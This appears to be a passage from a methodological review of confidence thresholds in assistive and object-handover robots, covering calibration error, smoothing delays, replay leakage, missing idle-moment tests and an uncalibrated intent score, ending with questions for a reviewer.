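The hysteresis weakens this limit, because the device keeps assisting until the confidence falls below the lower threshold. If the upper threshold is 0.8 and the lower one is 0.6, the limit during assistance is 0.6 − ε. The average calibration error is also a poor estimate of ε. An average of 0.07 over all predictions could come entirely from the quarter of predictions on which the gate acts, where the error would then be 0.28. At a threshold of 0.5, the guaranteed precision would be only 0.22. The precision measured in testing was far higher, at 0.80, but it is not guaranteed.

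The replay also smoothed the probabilities over time after calibrating them, so the smoothed values may not be calibrated. Smoothing also delays the response. If each new reading has a weight of 0.2 and the confidence jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, the smoothed value passes 0.5 at the second reading but 0.8 only at the ninth. At 25 readings per second, nine readings take 0.36 seconds, which is most of the half-second between the end of the input and the start of the movement.

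Another filter in the replay keeps only moments when "the assist verb" is among the three most likely actions, but it is unclear what this term means. If it means the action the device selected, the filter is an ordinary extra check. If it means the action the person performed next, the replay uses information a real device would not have, and the precision is too high.

The largest gap in the test is that it leaves out moments when no action is about to start. Every input in the recordings ends half a second before a real action, but a device in use also has to handle pauses, hesitation and tremor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moments precede an action, and the gate acts in 25 of those and is right in 20. If it also acts in 5% of the other 900 moments, it adds 45 wrong assists, and its precision falls from 80% to 29%. Gaus and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded movements are smoother than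 those of the device's intended users, and that it still needs testing with them.

A threshold on an uncalibrated score is even harder to interpret. *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction* (2026) describes a robot that takes objects from people. The robot's intent score is the confidence that the person is looking at it, from 0 to 1, plus 2.5 times the object's approach speed in metres per second. A threshold of 0.60 produced false positives in 72.5% of video frames without a handover. A threshold of 0.90 reduced this to 9.8% but often missed the handover, leaving the robot and the person waiting for each other. By this formula, a steady gaze scores 1.0 and exceeds both thresholds even if the object is not moving.

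### Questions for a reviewer

1. What would the monitor score if it always halted, and if it never did?
2. Of the actions that the robot carried out, how many were unintended, and how many intended actions did the monitor block?
3. Do the printed formulas and thresholds reproduce the reported halt rate, including for a completely certain reading?
4. How does the full monitor compare with its best single check when both halt equally often?
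5. Is the confidence still calibrated at the point where the gate uses it, after any mixing or smoothing, and for the readings above the threshold?
6. Did the test include moments when the person wanted nothing, and people like the intended users?
7. If an input disappears or the person changes their mind, how many seconds pass before the robot responds, and is its response safe while it is holding something?
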